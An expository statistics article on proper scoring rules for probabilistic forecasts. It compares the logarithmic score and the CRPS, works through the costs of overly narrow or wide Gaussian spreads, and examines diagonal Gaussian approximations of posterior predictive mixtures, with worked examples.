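*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) applies the Gaussian score to odometry, the estimation of a vehicle's position from its own sensors. In the paper's introductory example, an error of 2 cm scores 2.1 nats when the stated variance is 4 cm², the square of the error, and 49 nats when the stated variance is a hundred times smaller.

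Their scaling law concerns positions in three dimensions. It holds the error fixed and multiplies all the stated variances and covariances by the same factor. The score then has one minimum, where the squared error in stated units equals three, the number of dimensions. In one dimension it equals one at the minimum, which again gives s² = r².

The law can show whether a narrower spread is justified. When a change in a program's settings shrinks the stated spread, the error in stated units stays the same if the errors shrink in proportion. If the errors don't shrink, the squared error in stated units rises at a rate the law predicts. Rønning and colleagues varied the settings of four programs that track position with laser scans. On 22 of the 23 combinations of program and route, the results were consistent with the second pattern, in which the stated spread shrinks but accuracy doesn't improve.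 On two public datasets, the term for width contributed between −45 and −32 nats to the programs' scores, while the term for error contributed between a thousand and ten million, more than any realistic narrowing could offset.

### What a wrong spread costs

Subtracting the entropy of a Gaussian truth, ½ log(2πσ²) + ½, from the expected score leaves the KL divergence:

KL = log(s/σ) + (σ² + b²)/(2s²) − ½.

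The table gives its value when the mean is correct (b = 0). The last column gives the size of the bias that would produce the same value if the forecaster stated the right spread.

| s/σ | KL cost (nats) | (log s/σ)² | Equally costly bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 5.30 | 9.7σ |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.27σ |
| 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.34σ |
| 1.25 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.29σ |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80σ |
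| 10 | 1.81 | 5.30 | 1.90σ |

When the forecast standard deviation s is close to the true value σ, the penalty for the error in spread is about (log s/σ)², which is the same whether s is too large or too small by a given factor. A 10% error adds only about 0.01 nats per forecast, so modest errors matter little. The next term in the expansion is −⅔(log s/σ)³, which raises the penalty for a forecast that is too narrow and lowers it for one that is too wide. This difference grows quickly with the size of the error. A forecast with half the true spread receives the same penalty as one with 3.55 times the true spread.

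If the forecast's standard deviation is already much too large, making it ten times larger adds about log 10 = 2.3 nats to the penalty, but if it is already much too small, making it ten times smaller multiplies the penalty by roughly a hundred.

A narrow spread also increases the penalty for errors in the mean, because the bias b enters as b²/(2s²). A bias of half the true standard deviation σ adds 0.125 nats at s = σ, 0.5 at s = σ/2 and 0.03 at s = 2σ. Improving the mean of a very wide forecast therefore improves its score only slightly.

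If the mean is biased, the table still applies with r in place of σ, plus a fixed penalty of ½ log(1 + b²/σ²) for the bias itself. No choice of spread can remove this penalty.

All of these penalties depend on ratios. Halving the spread adds a penalty of 0.81 nats whether the airport's σ is 1°C or 4°C. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) call this property local scale invariance and prove that the logarithmic score has it for a broad class of distributions. The CRPS lacks it because its penalties grow in proportion to σ. An average CRPS over both airports would therefore depend mostly on who forecasts better at the more variable one. Bolin and Wallin think this is often, but not always, undesirable. With disease cases by county, for instance, a grader may want counties with more people to count for more.

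### Why short tests can mislead

The expected penalties are a poor guide to the score on any one day. When the mean is correct, the squared error divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a standard deviation of √2. The standard deviation of a single score is then 0.71 × (σ/s)², which is 0.71 nats when the forecast spread is right and 2.83 nats when it is half the right size. The 0.71 is the same for every σ because rescaling only adds a constant to every score, as *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) points out for distributions in general.

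With 25 test cases, the standard error of the average score is 0.14 for the perfect forecast and 0.57 for the forecast with half the true spread. The latter is large compared with the expected gap of 0.81 between their scores.

Most of the noise in the narrow forecast's score comes from a few bad days. Compared with the perfect forecast on the same outcome, it can gain at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, when the outcome lands exactly on the mean, but its possible loss is unlimited. Small gains are common enough that the narrow forecast scores better than the perfect one on 50.3% of days. It also scores better in 24% of tests with four independent cases, 8% with ten and 2% with twenty. A forecast with twice the true spread scores better than the perfect one on only 17% of days.

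Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) study this problem for other proper scores in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*. They drew 100,000 test sets from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the true distribution with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.85. The table shows how often the narrower forecast had the better average score. The last two columns come from their simulation, and the column for the logarithmic score follows from the chi-squared distribution. The 99% quantile score evaluates only the value that the forecaster expects the outcome to exceed 1% of the time.

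| Cases per test set | Logarithmic score | CRPS | 99% quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 91% |
| 28 | 30% | 31% | 58% |
| 100 | 14% | 16% | 37% |

Averaging the scores over all test sets still picked the true distribution every time, because the average reflects the size of the rare large losses, which a count of wins ignores. Corani and colleagues therefore recommend comparing average scores when the two methods disagree, and the same reasoning applies to the logarithmic score.

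Even with averaged scores, detecting a small error in the spread takes many cases. If the spread is wrong by 10%, the expected penalty reaches two standard errors of the paired difference only at about 800 independent cases. It takes 28 cases if the forecast has half the true spread and 11 if it has double. The wide forecast takes fewer cases, despite its smaller average penalty, because its penalty varies much less from day to day.

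### The CRPS and the opposite preference

If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, the formula for the CRPS is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is the step at the outcome, 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The units are those of the outcome. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. On the 23°C day, the narrow forecaster's CRPS was 2.44°C and the wide forecaster's 1.79°C. That is a much milder verdict than the logarithmic score's, under which the wide forecast was better by a factor of 17 in density.

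Bolin and Wallin give the expected CRPS when both the forecast and the truth are Gaussian. With their sign reversed, so that lower is better, and the mean correct, it is √(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − s/√π, where s is the forecast's standard deviation and σ is the true one. The perfect forecast scores 0.56σ. Halving the spread adds 0.046σ and doubling it adds 0.092σ. A spread ten times too small adds 0.18σ, and one ten times too large adds 1.81σ. The CRPS therefore penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow by the same factor, whereas the logarithmic score does the opposite.

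The CRPS and the logarithmic score differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who has the right mean but claims complete certainty loses only 0.23σ under the CRPS, while their logarithmic score is infinitely bad. For Rønning and colleagues' laser-tracking programs, the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several dimensions, was within two percent of the plain average error because the stated spreads were too small to affect it much. The energy score alone would hardly have revealed the overconfidence.

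Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A scale family is a set of distributions that differ only by stretching, such as Gaussians with mean zero. In every scale family, the CRPS penalizes a spread that is k times too large more than one that is k times too small, for any k above 1. The logarithmic score penalizes the spread that is too small more heavily for Gaussian, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull families. They also find the asymmetry in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, retail sales and temperature extremes. In one sentence about their synthetic experiment, they write that the logarithmic score favors forecasts that are too narrow, but this conflicts with their own theorem and with the formula above.

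The result depends on comparing errors by the same factor. If we compare errors of the same absolute size instead, the CRPS, like the logarithmic score, can penalize the narrow forecast more. Stating a standard deviation of 0.5σ adds 0.046σ to the CRPS, while stating 1.5σ adds only 0.028σ. The CRPS therefore doesn't always encourage overconfidence. Factors seem the more natural comparison for a spread, since it can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, though the choice is partly a convention.

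By contrast, both scores penalize errors in the mean symmetrically in the Gaussian case, so a mean that is 1°C too high gets the same penalty as one that is 1°C too low. The logarithmic score can lose this symmetry when the distribution is skewed.

### Why the direction differs

The proof for the CRPS uses two properties of the extra expected score from forecasting F when the truth is G, which is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves it unchanged, and stretching both by a factor of k multiplies it by k. If a forecast is k times too wide, swapping shows that its extra score equals that of forecasting G when the truth is k times wider than G. Shrinking both by k then divides the extra score by k and gives a forecast that is k times too narrow for the truth G. The extra score of the wide forecast is therefore exactly k times that of the narrow one, which is why 0.092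 is double 0.046 and 1.81 is ten times 0.18.

The KL divergence doesn't change when both distributions stretch, but it does change when they swap places, so this argument fails. For Gaussians we can compare the two costs directly. The cost of a spread k times too small minus the cost of one k times too large is

½(k² − 1/k²) − 2 log k.

This is zero at k = 1, and its derivative, (k² − 1)²/k³, is positive for every k > 1, so the narrow forecast always has the larger penalty.

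Buchweitz and colleagues extend the result to exponential families, whose densities have the form h(y) exp[ηT(y) − A(η)]. For a Gaussian with a known mean, the parameter η is proportional to 1/s². The KL divergence is the gap between the curve A and its tangent line at the true η, so the penalty is larger on the side where A moves away from the line faster. Multiplying and dividing η by the same factor give equal penalties if the second derivative of A falls as 1/η³. For the Gaussian it falls more slowly, as 1/η², so the penalty is larger for stating too large an η, which means too small a spread.

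The penalties differ for other families of distributions. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped but has far heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its KL divergence is log[(s + σ)²/(4sσ)], where s and σ are now the scale parameters. Swapping s and σ leaves this unchanged, so a scale that is too large by some factor receives the same penalty as one that is too small by that factor. For a factor of two, the penalty is 0.12 nats. A scale ten times too small has a penalty of 1.11 nats, compared with 47.2 for the Gaussian, because the heavy tails still give distant outcomes a reasonable density.

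The asymmetry is reversed for the inverse gamma distribution. An inverse gamma quantity is the reciprocal of a gamma quantity, and taking reciprocals leaves the KL divergence unchanged but turns a scale that is too large into one that is too small. For a waiting time with an exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma, the KL divergence is 0.31 nats if the forecast has half the true scale and 0.19 if it has double. For the reciprocal of the waiting time, the two values are swapped. The asymmetry is also reversed for Poisson counts, though their parameter sets both the mean and the variance. When the true average is 5 events, the KL divergence is 1.53 nats for a forecast of 10 and 0.97 for a forecast of 2.5.

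The logarithmic score therefore favours wide forecasts partly because of the logarithm and partly because a Gaussian density falls very quickly away from its centre.

Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) compares forecasts whose errors are equal and opposite, such as forecasts of 80% and 60% for an event with a true probability of 70%. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.028 for the first and 0.022 for the second, so the less certain forecast has the better expected logarithmic score, while the expected Brier score is the same for both. Machete also finds that the expected CRPS is the same for two densities that differ from the truth by equal and opposite amounts. This doesn't contradict Buchweitz and colleagues, because a Gaussian with half the true spread and one with double are not equal and opposite errors in that sense.

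Machete concludes that choosing a score means choosing which departures from the truth to prefer, and that the choice should depend on how the forecast will be used. Machete recommends the logarithmic score for drought forecasts, where underestimating the risk could leave people short of water. The score also seems sensible wherever overconfidence is the main worry, because it penalizes forecasts that leave out real possibilities.

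### Hedging when the spread may change

These asymmetries matter to a forecaster who suspects that the future will differ from the past. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the distribution of past outcomes exactly, including its standard deviation σ, and must issue a distribution from the same family for future outcomes. The future standard deviation may differ from σ, and it is as likely to rise by any given factor as to fall by it. The question is whether the forecaster should still state σ.

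Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who states a Gaussian but is unsure of the future variance should state the average of the possible variances. If the standard deviation is as likely to rise from σ by some factor as to fall by the same factor, this average is larger than σ², because the rise adds more to the variance than the fall removes. For example, if σ is 1 and the future standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the average variance is (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125, so the best standard deviation to state is 1.46. Compared with stating the true future standard deviation, stating 1 loses 0.56 nats on average and stating 1.46 loses 0.38.

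Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, because the forecaster guards against being wrong by reporting something other than what the past data support. Properness still makes the honest report the best one, despite the apparent conflict with hedging. A forecaster who thinks that the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 believes that the next outcome follows an equal mixture of the two Gaussians, not a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Reporting that mixture loses 0.25 nats on average, which is less than reporting any single Gaussian would lose. The mixture plays the same role as the posterior predictive did for a forecaster with several possible truths.

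Buchweitz and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is optimal, but point out that the forecaster would need to know the whole distribution of possible changes to report it. Their result is useful to forecasters who know less. One who knows only that increases and decreases are equally likely can still be sure that some widening will help, though not how much.

The best spread may be only slightly wider than σ. If the logarithm of the future standard deviation is Gaussian around log σ with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best spread is 9% above σ and improves the score by less than 0.01 nats per forecast, on average, compared with using σ. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best spread is 28% above σ and the improvement is 0.07 nats.

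The CRPS also rewards widening the forecast in the two-point example, but only to a standard deviation of 1.15. This is consistent with its heavier penalty on wide forecasts in the earlier comparison, which varied the forecast while holding the truth fixed. Here the truth varies for a given forecast. Penalties under the CRPS grow with the true spread, so a possible standard deviation of 2 has more influence than a possible 0.5 and makes the best forecast wider.

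Even the best single Gaussian scores 0.12 nats worse than the mixture under the logarithmic score. It has the same variance as the mixture, so the loss comes entirely from the difference in shape. The mixture has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and no Gaussian can reproduce both.

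## Scoring a posterior predictive as a diagonal Gaussian

A Bayesian model's posterior predictive is usually also a mixture, because it averages the forecasts from many parameter draws. Researchers often replace it with a single Gaussian before scoring it. If the outcome has D components, such as the noon temperatures at D airports, they commonly use the diagonal Gaussian approximation, which keeps each component's predictive mean and variance and sets all correlations to zero.

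One reason to use a single Gaussian is that quantiles and probabilities are easier to compute from it than from a mixture. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) did so for this reason in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several neural networks from different random starting points, treated them as an equally weighted mixture, and then replaced the mixture with a Gaussian. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the same formulas but mistakenly calls the resulting Gaussian a mixture.

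### The algorithm

For each test input x with outcome y = (y₁, …, y_D):

1. Take M draws from the posterior, or M trained networks. Draw j gives a mean m_jd and a noise variance v_jd for each component d.
2. Average the means: m_d = (1/M) Σ_j m_jd.
3. Add the average noise variance to the variance of the means: s_d² = (1/M) Σ_j v_jd + (1/M) Σ_j (m_jd − m_d)².
4. Score each component: ½ log(2πs_d²) + (y_d − m_d)²/(2s_d²).
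5. Add the D scores.

Then average the totals over all the test inputs.

Step 3 is the law of total variance. If we pick a draw at random and simulate an outcome from it, the outcome differs from m_d by the simulated noise plus the gap between that draw's mean and m_d. The noise averages zero within every draw, so the product of the noise and the gap also averages zero. The average squared difference is therefore the average noise variance plus the variance of the means.

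Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write the variance as the average of v_jd + m_jd², minus m_d². This is the same quantity, but computing it this way can lose precision. If the means are around 300, as for temperatures in kelvin, their squares are around 90,000, and single-precision arithmetic stores numbers of that size only to the nearest 0.008. A variance of 0.0001 would be lost to rounding. The form in step 3 avoids this by subtracting before squaring.

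Some models can produce only simulated outcomes, without the means and variances behind them. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) studies a Gaussian fitted to such outcomes, one per draw. As the number of draws grows, this Gaussian approaches the one given by the steps above, but the simulated noise adds randomness that step 3 avoids.

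### A worked example

Suppose a single component has three draws with means of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The forecast mean is m = 1.0. The variance of the means is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107, so s² = 0.04 + 0.107 = 0.147. If the outcome is 1.2, the score is −0.0409 + 0.1364 = 0.096.

To get the mixture score, we average the three densities at 1.2, which are 0.022, 1.210 and 1.210. The average is 0.814, so the score is 0.206. The Gaussian has the better score on this outcome, even though it only approximates the mixture.

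This happens because the mixture has a nearly flat top, with a density between 0.75 and 0.85 from 0.6 to 1.4, while the Gaussian reaches a density of 1.04 at the mean. The Gaussian gives more density than the mixture to outcomes within about 0.27 of the mean or more than about 0.73 away, and less to those in between. If outcomes came from the mixture, the Gaussian would have the better score 48% of the time.

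When outcomes come from the mixture p̄, the Gaussian q still scores worse on average. The expected score of q minus the expected score of p̄ is KL(p̄||q), which is never negative and is 0.03 nats here. The table also includes two Gaussians with the same mean, each with a variance that leaves out one of the two parts in step 3.

| Density | Score at 1.2 | Expected score if outcomes follow the mixture |
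|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.206 | 0.429 |
| Gaussian, s² = 0.147 | 0.096 | 0.459 |
| Gaussian without the noise variance, s² = 0.107 | −0.013 | 0.487 |
| Gaussian without the variance of the means, s² = 0.04 | −0.190 | 1.143 |

The ranking for an outcome of 1.2 is the reverse of the ranking by expected score. This outcome is 0.2 from the forecast mean, about half the predictive standard deviation of 0.38, so densities concentrated in the centre score better.

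### Mistakes in the variance and the total

Leaving out the noise variance has little effect in the table, but the error grows as the model improves. The variance of the means measures only how much the draws disagree, and they usually agree more closely as the data accumulate. Suppose the three means are 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. With the noise variance included, an outcome of 1.2 is one standard deviation from the centre and the correct score is −0.19. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the score is 71.8.

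Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise. Networks that also learned the noise variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of point predictions did.

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, describe a simpler Gaussian approximation that makes the opposite omission, keeping the average noise variance but dropping the variance of the means. They use it as one of several ways to estimate uncertainty. As a forecast to be scored, it is overconfident wherever the means differ between draws, and in the example it scores 0.68 nats worse than the Gaussian with the full variance.

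Step 5 gives the total score for all D components, but a paper may divide it by D. With 50 components, a gap of 0.1 nats per component is a gap of 5 nats in total, so one paper's total is not directly comparable with another's average. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) uses minus twice the joint log density of all the test outcomes, which doubles every difference and does not divide by the number of cases.

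### Why matching means and variances is best

Among all diagonal Gaussians, the one with the mixture's own means and variances has the smallest KL(p̄||q). The proof works for any p̄ with finite variances and a finite entropy. Let its component means be μ̄_d and its component variances V_d. We can write

KL(p̄||q) = E_p̄[−log q] − H(p̄).

The entropy H(p̄) does not depend on q, so only the expected score matters. The log density of a diagonal Gaussian is a sum over components, which gives

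E_p̄[−log q] = Σ_d { ½ log(2πs_d²) + [V_d + (m_d − μ̄_d)²]/(2s_d²) }.

Each m_d and s_d appears in only one term, so we can minimise the terms separately. Setting m_d = μ̄_d removes the squared bias, whatever the variance. This leaves a one-dimensional problem with no bias, for which the best variance is s_d² = V_d. The solution doesn't depend on the correlations in p̄, because the log density of q contains no products of different components.

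Herbrich's *Minimising the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* shows the general rule behind this result, which is that the closest member of an exponential family is the one whose expected sufficient statistics equal the target's. For a diagonal Gaussian, these statistics are each y_d and its square. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix adds the products of different components, so it matches the covariances too. *Optimal Gaussian approximations to the posterior for log-linear models with Diaconis-Ylvisaker priors* (2015) applies the full-covariance version to models for tables of counts, where the posterior is not Gaussian but its closest Gaussian in this sense has the same mean and covariance matrix.

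### What the approximation loses

With the means and variances matched, each component of the expected score equals ½ log(2πeV_d). Let p̄_d be the distribution of component d alone. Adding and subtracting the entropies H(p̄_d) splits the remaining divergence in two:

KL(p̄||q) = [Σ_d H(p̄_d) − H(p̄)] + Σ_d [½ log(2πeV_d) − H(p̄_d)].

The first bracket is the KL divergence from p̄ to the product of its separate components. It measures the dependence between the components and is zero only if they are independent. Each term in the last sum is the KL divergence from one component to the Gaussian with the same mean and variance, so it measures how non-Gaussian that component is. None of these terms can be negative, so they can't cancel each other.

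**Dependence.** Suppose p̄ is a Gaussian forecast for two neighbouring airports, with variance 1 at each and correlation ρ = 0.9. Each component is exactly normal, so the whole loss comes from ignoring the correlation and equals −½ log(1 − ρ²) = −½ log 0.19 = 0.83 nats.

The diagonal Gaussian matches the temperature distribution at each airport exactly but omits the correlation between them. If both temperatures are one standard deviation above their means, the correlated forecast scores 1.53 and the diagonal one 2.84. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the diagonal forecast still scores 2.84, but the correlated one scores 11.0. Days with such opposite deviations are rare under p̄, so the correlated forecast has the better average score.

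The loss is small for weak correlations, at 0.05 nats for ρ = 0.3 and 0.14 nats for ρ = 0.5. It can be large when there are many components, for example 9.3 nats per test case with ten components and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

The components can be correlated because their means vary together across draws, even when the noise within each draw is independent. Suppose each of the three draws from the worked example gives the same mean to two components: 0.6 and 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, or 1.4 and 1.4. The covariance between the components is the variance of the means, 0.107, and each component has a total variance of 0.147, so their correlation is 0.73. The diagonal approximation discards this correlation, although the forecaster can compute it from the draws.

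Some loss can remain even when the correlation is zero. If four draws have means at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the two components are uncorrelated, but when the first is near 3, the second is probably near 0. Cardoso (2003) makes the same distinction between correlation and dependence in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, a paper on separating mixed signals, where independence involves the shape of the data as well as its correlations.

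Consider­ation of shape needs only a single component, whose predictive distribution here is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(a, b) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 1 + 9 = 10, so the matched Gaussian is N(0, 10), which has an entropy of 2.57 nats. The mixture's entropy is 2.11 nats, slightly less than the entropy of one peak plus log 2 for not knowing which peak. The loss from ignoring the mixture's shape is therefore 0.46 nats.

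The average loss does not show how badly the Gaussian fits at zero, where its density is highest and is 28 times the mixture's. *Closed-form Inference and Prediction in Gaussian Process State-Space Models* (2018) points out that predictions can split into several peaks when a physical system is near an unstable equilibrium, such as an upright pendulum that could fall either way. No Gaussian approximation can be expected to be close in such cases. However, the loss grows slowly as the peaks move apart, because a Gaussian wide enough to cover both still gives each a reasonable density. With peaks at −10 and 10, the loss is 1.61 nats.

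The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no closed form, so a forecaster generally needs numerical integration or simulation to find the loss. The average KL divergence from the individual draws to the matched Gaussian is much easier to calculate. Fishkov and colleagues show that, for a single component, it equals ½[log s² − average of log v_j]. In the worked example this is ½ log(0.147/0.04) = 0.65 nats. Of this, 0.62 is the average divergence from the draws to the mixture, which reflects disagreement among the draws and would remain if the forecaster reported the mixture. The other 0.03 comes from replacing the mixture with the Gaussian, and corresponds to what Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap.

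### The link to the Dawid-Sebastiani score

For each component, the score in step 4 equals ½(log 2π + Dawid-Sebastiani score). Krüger and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score of the models' Gaussian approximations therefore gives the same ranking as the Dawid-Sebastiani score of the original forecasts. With D components the constant becomes (D/2) log 2π, which doesn't affect the ranking either. According to Buchweitz and colleagues, researchers in meteorology, epidemiology and economics have used the Dawid-Sebastiani score or its multivariate form to approximate other scores, including the logarithmic one.

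As a score for the original forecasts, the procedure is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who reports the true distribution gets the best expected score, but so does anyone who reports the right mean and variance for each component. Suppose the truth is the two-peaked mixture with peaks at −3 and 3. One forecaster reports exactly that, and another reports N(0, 10). The procedure turns both into N(0, 10), so they tie on every outcome, even though only the first forecast makes outcomes near zero very unlikely. Both have an expected score of 2.57, whereas the mixture score would give the first forecaster 2.11.

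Taking more draws does not fix this. Krüger and colleagues call an approximation consistent if its expected score converges to that of the exact posterior predictive as the number of draws grows. A Gaussian approximation is inconsistent under the logarithmic score unless the posterior predictive is itself Gaussian, but it is consistent under the Dawid-Sebastiani score whenever the variance is finite and positive. For the average of the draws' densities, they prove consistency under the logarithmic score only when outcomes are restricted to a bounded interval and some continuity conditions hold, though they believe it holds more widely.

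They suggest that the failure may not matter much in practice, because the result is still a proper score. That seems right when the user needs only the means and variances. It is harder to defend when a model's advantage lies in its tails or separate peaks, because the procedure removes that advantage before comparing the models.

### Which KL divergence the average measures

The average score still estimates an entropy plus an average KL divergence, but the forecast is now the Gaussian q, so the divergence is KL(p||q), where p is the true density. This can be larger or smaller than KL(p||p̄), the divergence from the truth to the posterior predictive. The result that the Gaussian scores worse than the mixture on average assumes that outcomes come from the mixture, but real outcomes come from p.

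For example, suppose the true posterior for the level in the worked example is a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and variance 0.107. With a noise variance of 0.04, the exact posterior predictive is N(1.0, 0.147), the same as the Gaussian approximation. The three-draw mixture is less accurate here, and its flat top comes only from having so few draws. If outcomes follow the exact posterior predictive, the mixture's expected log score is 0.04 nats lower than the Gaussian approximation's.

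Krüger and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor approximation to a misspecified model can forecast better than the model's exact posterior predictive. They recommend improving the model instead of relying on this. A good score for the Gaussian is evidence that the Gaussian forecasts well, but it doesn't validate the mixture that the Gaussian approximates.

Dependence also plays a different role when both competing forecasts are diagonal. Let p_d be the true distribution of component d, and let q be any forecast with independent components q_d. Then

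KL(p||q) = KL(p||∏_d p_d) + Σ_d KL(p_d||q_d).

The first term on the right depends only on the truth, so it is the same for both forecasters and cancels when we subtract their scores. A comparison of two diagonal Gaussians thus tests only their forecasts for the separate components. If the true temperatures at the two airports have a correlation of 0.9, both forecasters lose the same 0.83 nats, and this loss affects the comparison only if one of them includes correlations. The comparison is adequate for a user who needs each temperature separately, but not for one who needs the probability that both airports freeze on the same day.

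### Gaussians fitted with the reverse divergence

Many methods fit a Gaussian by minimising KL(q||p̄), the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family, usually does this. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2025) analyses both divergences when the target is a correlated Gaussian and the approximation is a diagonal one. Minimising either divergence gives the correct means, but minimising KL(q||p̄) understates the variances of correlated components.

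Let C be the covariance matrix of p̄. With the means matched, the part of KL(q||p̄) that depends on the approximation is

½ Σ_d [(C⁻¹)_dd s_d² − log s_d²].

Setting the derivative with respect to s_d² to zero gives s_d² = 1/(C⁻¹)_dd, the variance of component d when all the other components are known. For two components with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the stated standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1. If outcomes follow p̄, this forecast loses 3.43 nats on average, compared with 0.83 for the Gaussian with matched variances.

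The two fits differ because KL(q||p̄) averages over the approximation q, while KL(p̄||q) averages over p̄. The density of two highly correlated components is a narrow ridge. KL(q||p̄) penalises q for placing probability off the ridge, which a diagonal Gaussian can avoid only by shrinking. KL(p̄||q) penalises q for giving too little density to any part of the ridge, so the Gaussian has to stretch along its whole length. For the mixture with peaks at −3 and 3, the best fit under KL(q||p̄) is centred on one of the peaks. Forecasting N(3, 1) would lose 8.3 nats on average under the logarithmic score, against 0.46 for N(0, 10).

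Margossian and colleagues prove that if the target's components are correlated, an approximation with independent components can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of C⁻¹, or the determinant of C, which for Gaussians determines the entropy. Matching the variances therefore gets the other two wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, it gives a determinant of 1, but the true determinant is 0.19. This overstates the entropy by ½ log(1/0.19) = 0.83 nats, the same as the loss from dependence.

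In Bayesian models, researchers usually apply variational inference to the parameters, then set the variance of the scored Gaussian from the resulting forecast draws. Suppose two parameters each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and minimizing KL(q||p̄) replaces them with independent ones of variance 0.19. The parameters then contribute a variance of 0.38 to a forecast that depends on their sum, instead of 3.8, and also 0.38 to one that depends on their difference, instead of 0.2. Understated parameter variances can therefore make a forecast too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others, and a bad score doesn't show whether the posterior or the Gaussian replacement caused it.

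### Independence across outputs and across test inputs

So far, "diagonal" has meant that the components of one outcome are independent. Some papers use it to mean that predictions at different test inputs are independent. *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (2022) compares approximations to a Gaussian process, a model whose forecasts at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The paper puts the predictive variances for all the test inputs on the diagonal of one covariance matrix and sets the correlations between inputs to zero, because its experiments concern predictions at individual inputs.

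That paper also takes the divergence from the approximate forecast to the exact one, which is the reverse of the order that corresponds to the logarithmic score. The paper's order penalizes overconfidence less. If the approximate standard deviation is half the exact one, it gives 0.32 nats per input instead of 0.81.

*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) also treats the test inputs separately, but keeps the full covariance matrix between the outputs at each input and computes the divergence from the exact forecast to the approximate one. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* includes correlations between outputs and between test locations in a single joint score.

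Averaging the scores over separate test inputs doesn't test dependence between the outcomes, which matters to anyone who will add forecasts together. It doesn't assume independence either, because the expected average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent. Suppose the three draws with means 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 describe an unknown level that stays the same for 30 days, with independent noise each day. The variance of the 30-day average is 0.107 + 0.04/30 = 0.108. Someone who treated the days as independent would calculate 0.147/30 = 0.005, which is too small by a factor of 22. Each day's forecast is the same in both cases, so scoring the days one at a time can't detect the error.

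### Alternatives and what they cost

A forecaster who has the draws can recover some or all of the lost information. The table shows the main options for a single test case, and its figures for the work include only the leading terms.

| Density | Expected loss relative to the mixture | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Gaussian | Dependence and shape | MD |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | Smaller by −½ log det R | MD² + D³/3 |
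| Product of separate mixtures | Dependence only | MD |
| Joint mixture | None | MD |

If R is the mixture's correlation matrix, the gain from using a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one is −½ log det R. This holds for any mixture shape, because the two Gaussians' expected scores differ only through the determinants of their covariance matrices. For the three draws that gave two components a correlation of 0.73, the gain is 0.38 nats. The remaining loss includes the effects of non-Gaussian shape and any dependence that correlation doesn't capture.

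With 1,000 components, a full covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries, and the D³/3 term comes to about 330 million operations per test case. If each draw has independent noise across components, the covariance matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a part built from the M draw means. Standard matrix identities then reduce the work to roughly DM² + M³ operations, or about 400,000 with 20 draws.

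The noise variance is essential here too, because the draw means alone give a singular covariance matrix when M is no larger than D. A singular matrix assigns zero variance in some directions, which makes the divergence from any Gaussian with a nonsingular covariance infinite. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* encounters singular matrices in some of its approximations. It excludes those cases from the average and reports how many there were, which readers need to know because the average covers only the cases where the approximation worked.

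*Learning Structured Gaussians to Approximate Deep Ensembles* (2022) uses a compromise between a diagonal and a full covariance for images, where D can be very large. It trains a single network to output a Gaussian with a sparse representation that retains some of the dependence between pixels. Training minimises the Gaussian's average logarithmic score on the ensemble's predictions, so it follows the same principle as moment matching, with the ensemble treated as the true distribution.

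The joint mixture score needs no Gaussian approximation of the whole:

mixture score = −log [(1/M) Σ_j ∏_d N(y_d; m_jd, v_jd)],

where N(y; a, b) is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The order of operations matters. Multiplying the component densities within each draw before averaging over the draws keeps the dependence. Averaging each component over the draws first and then multiplying gives the product of separate mixtures, which has the right shape for every component but treats them as independent.

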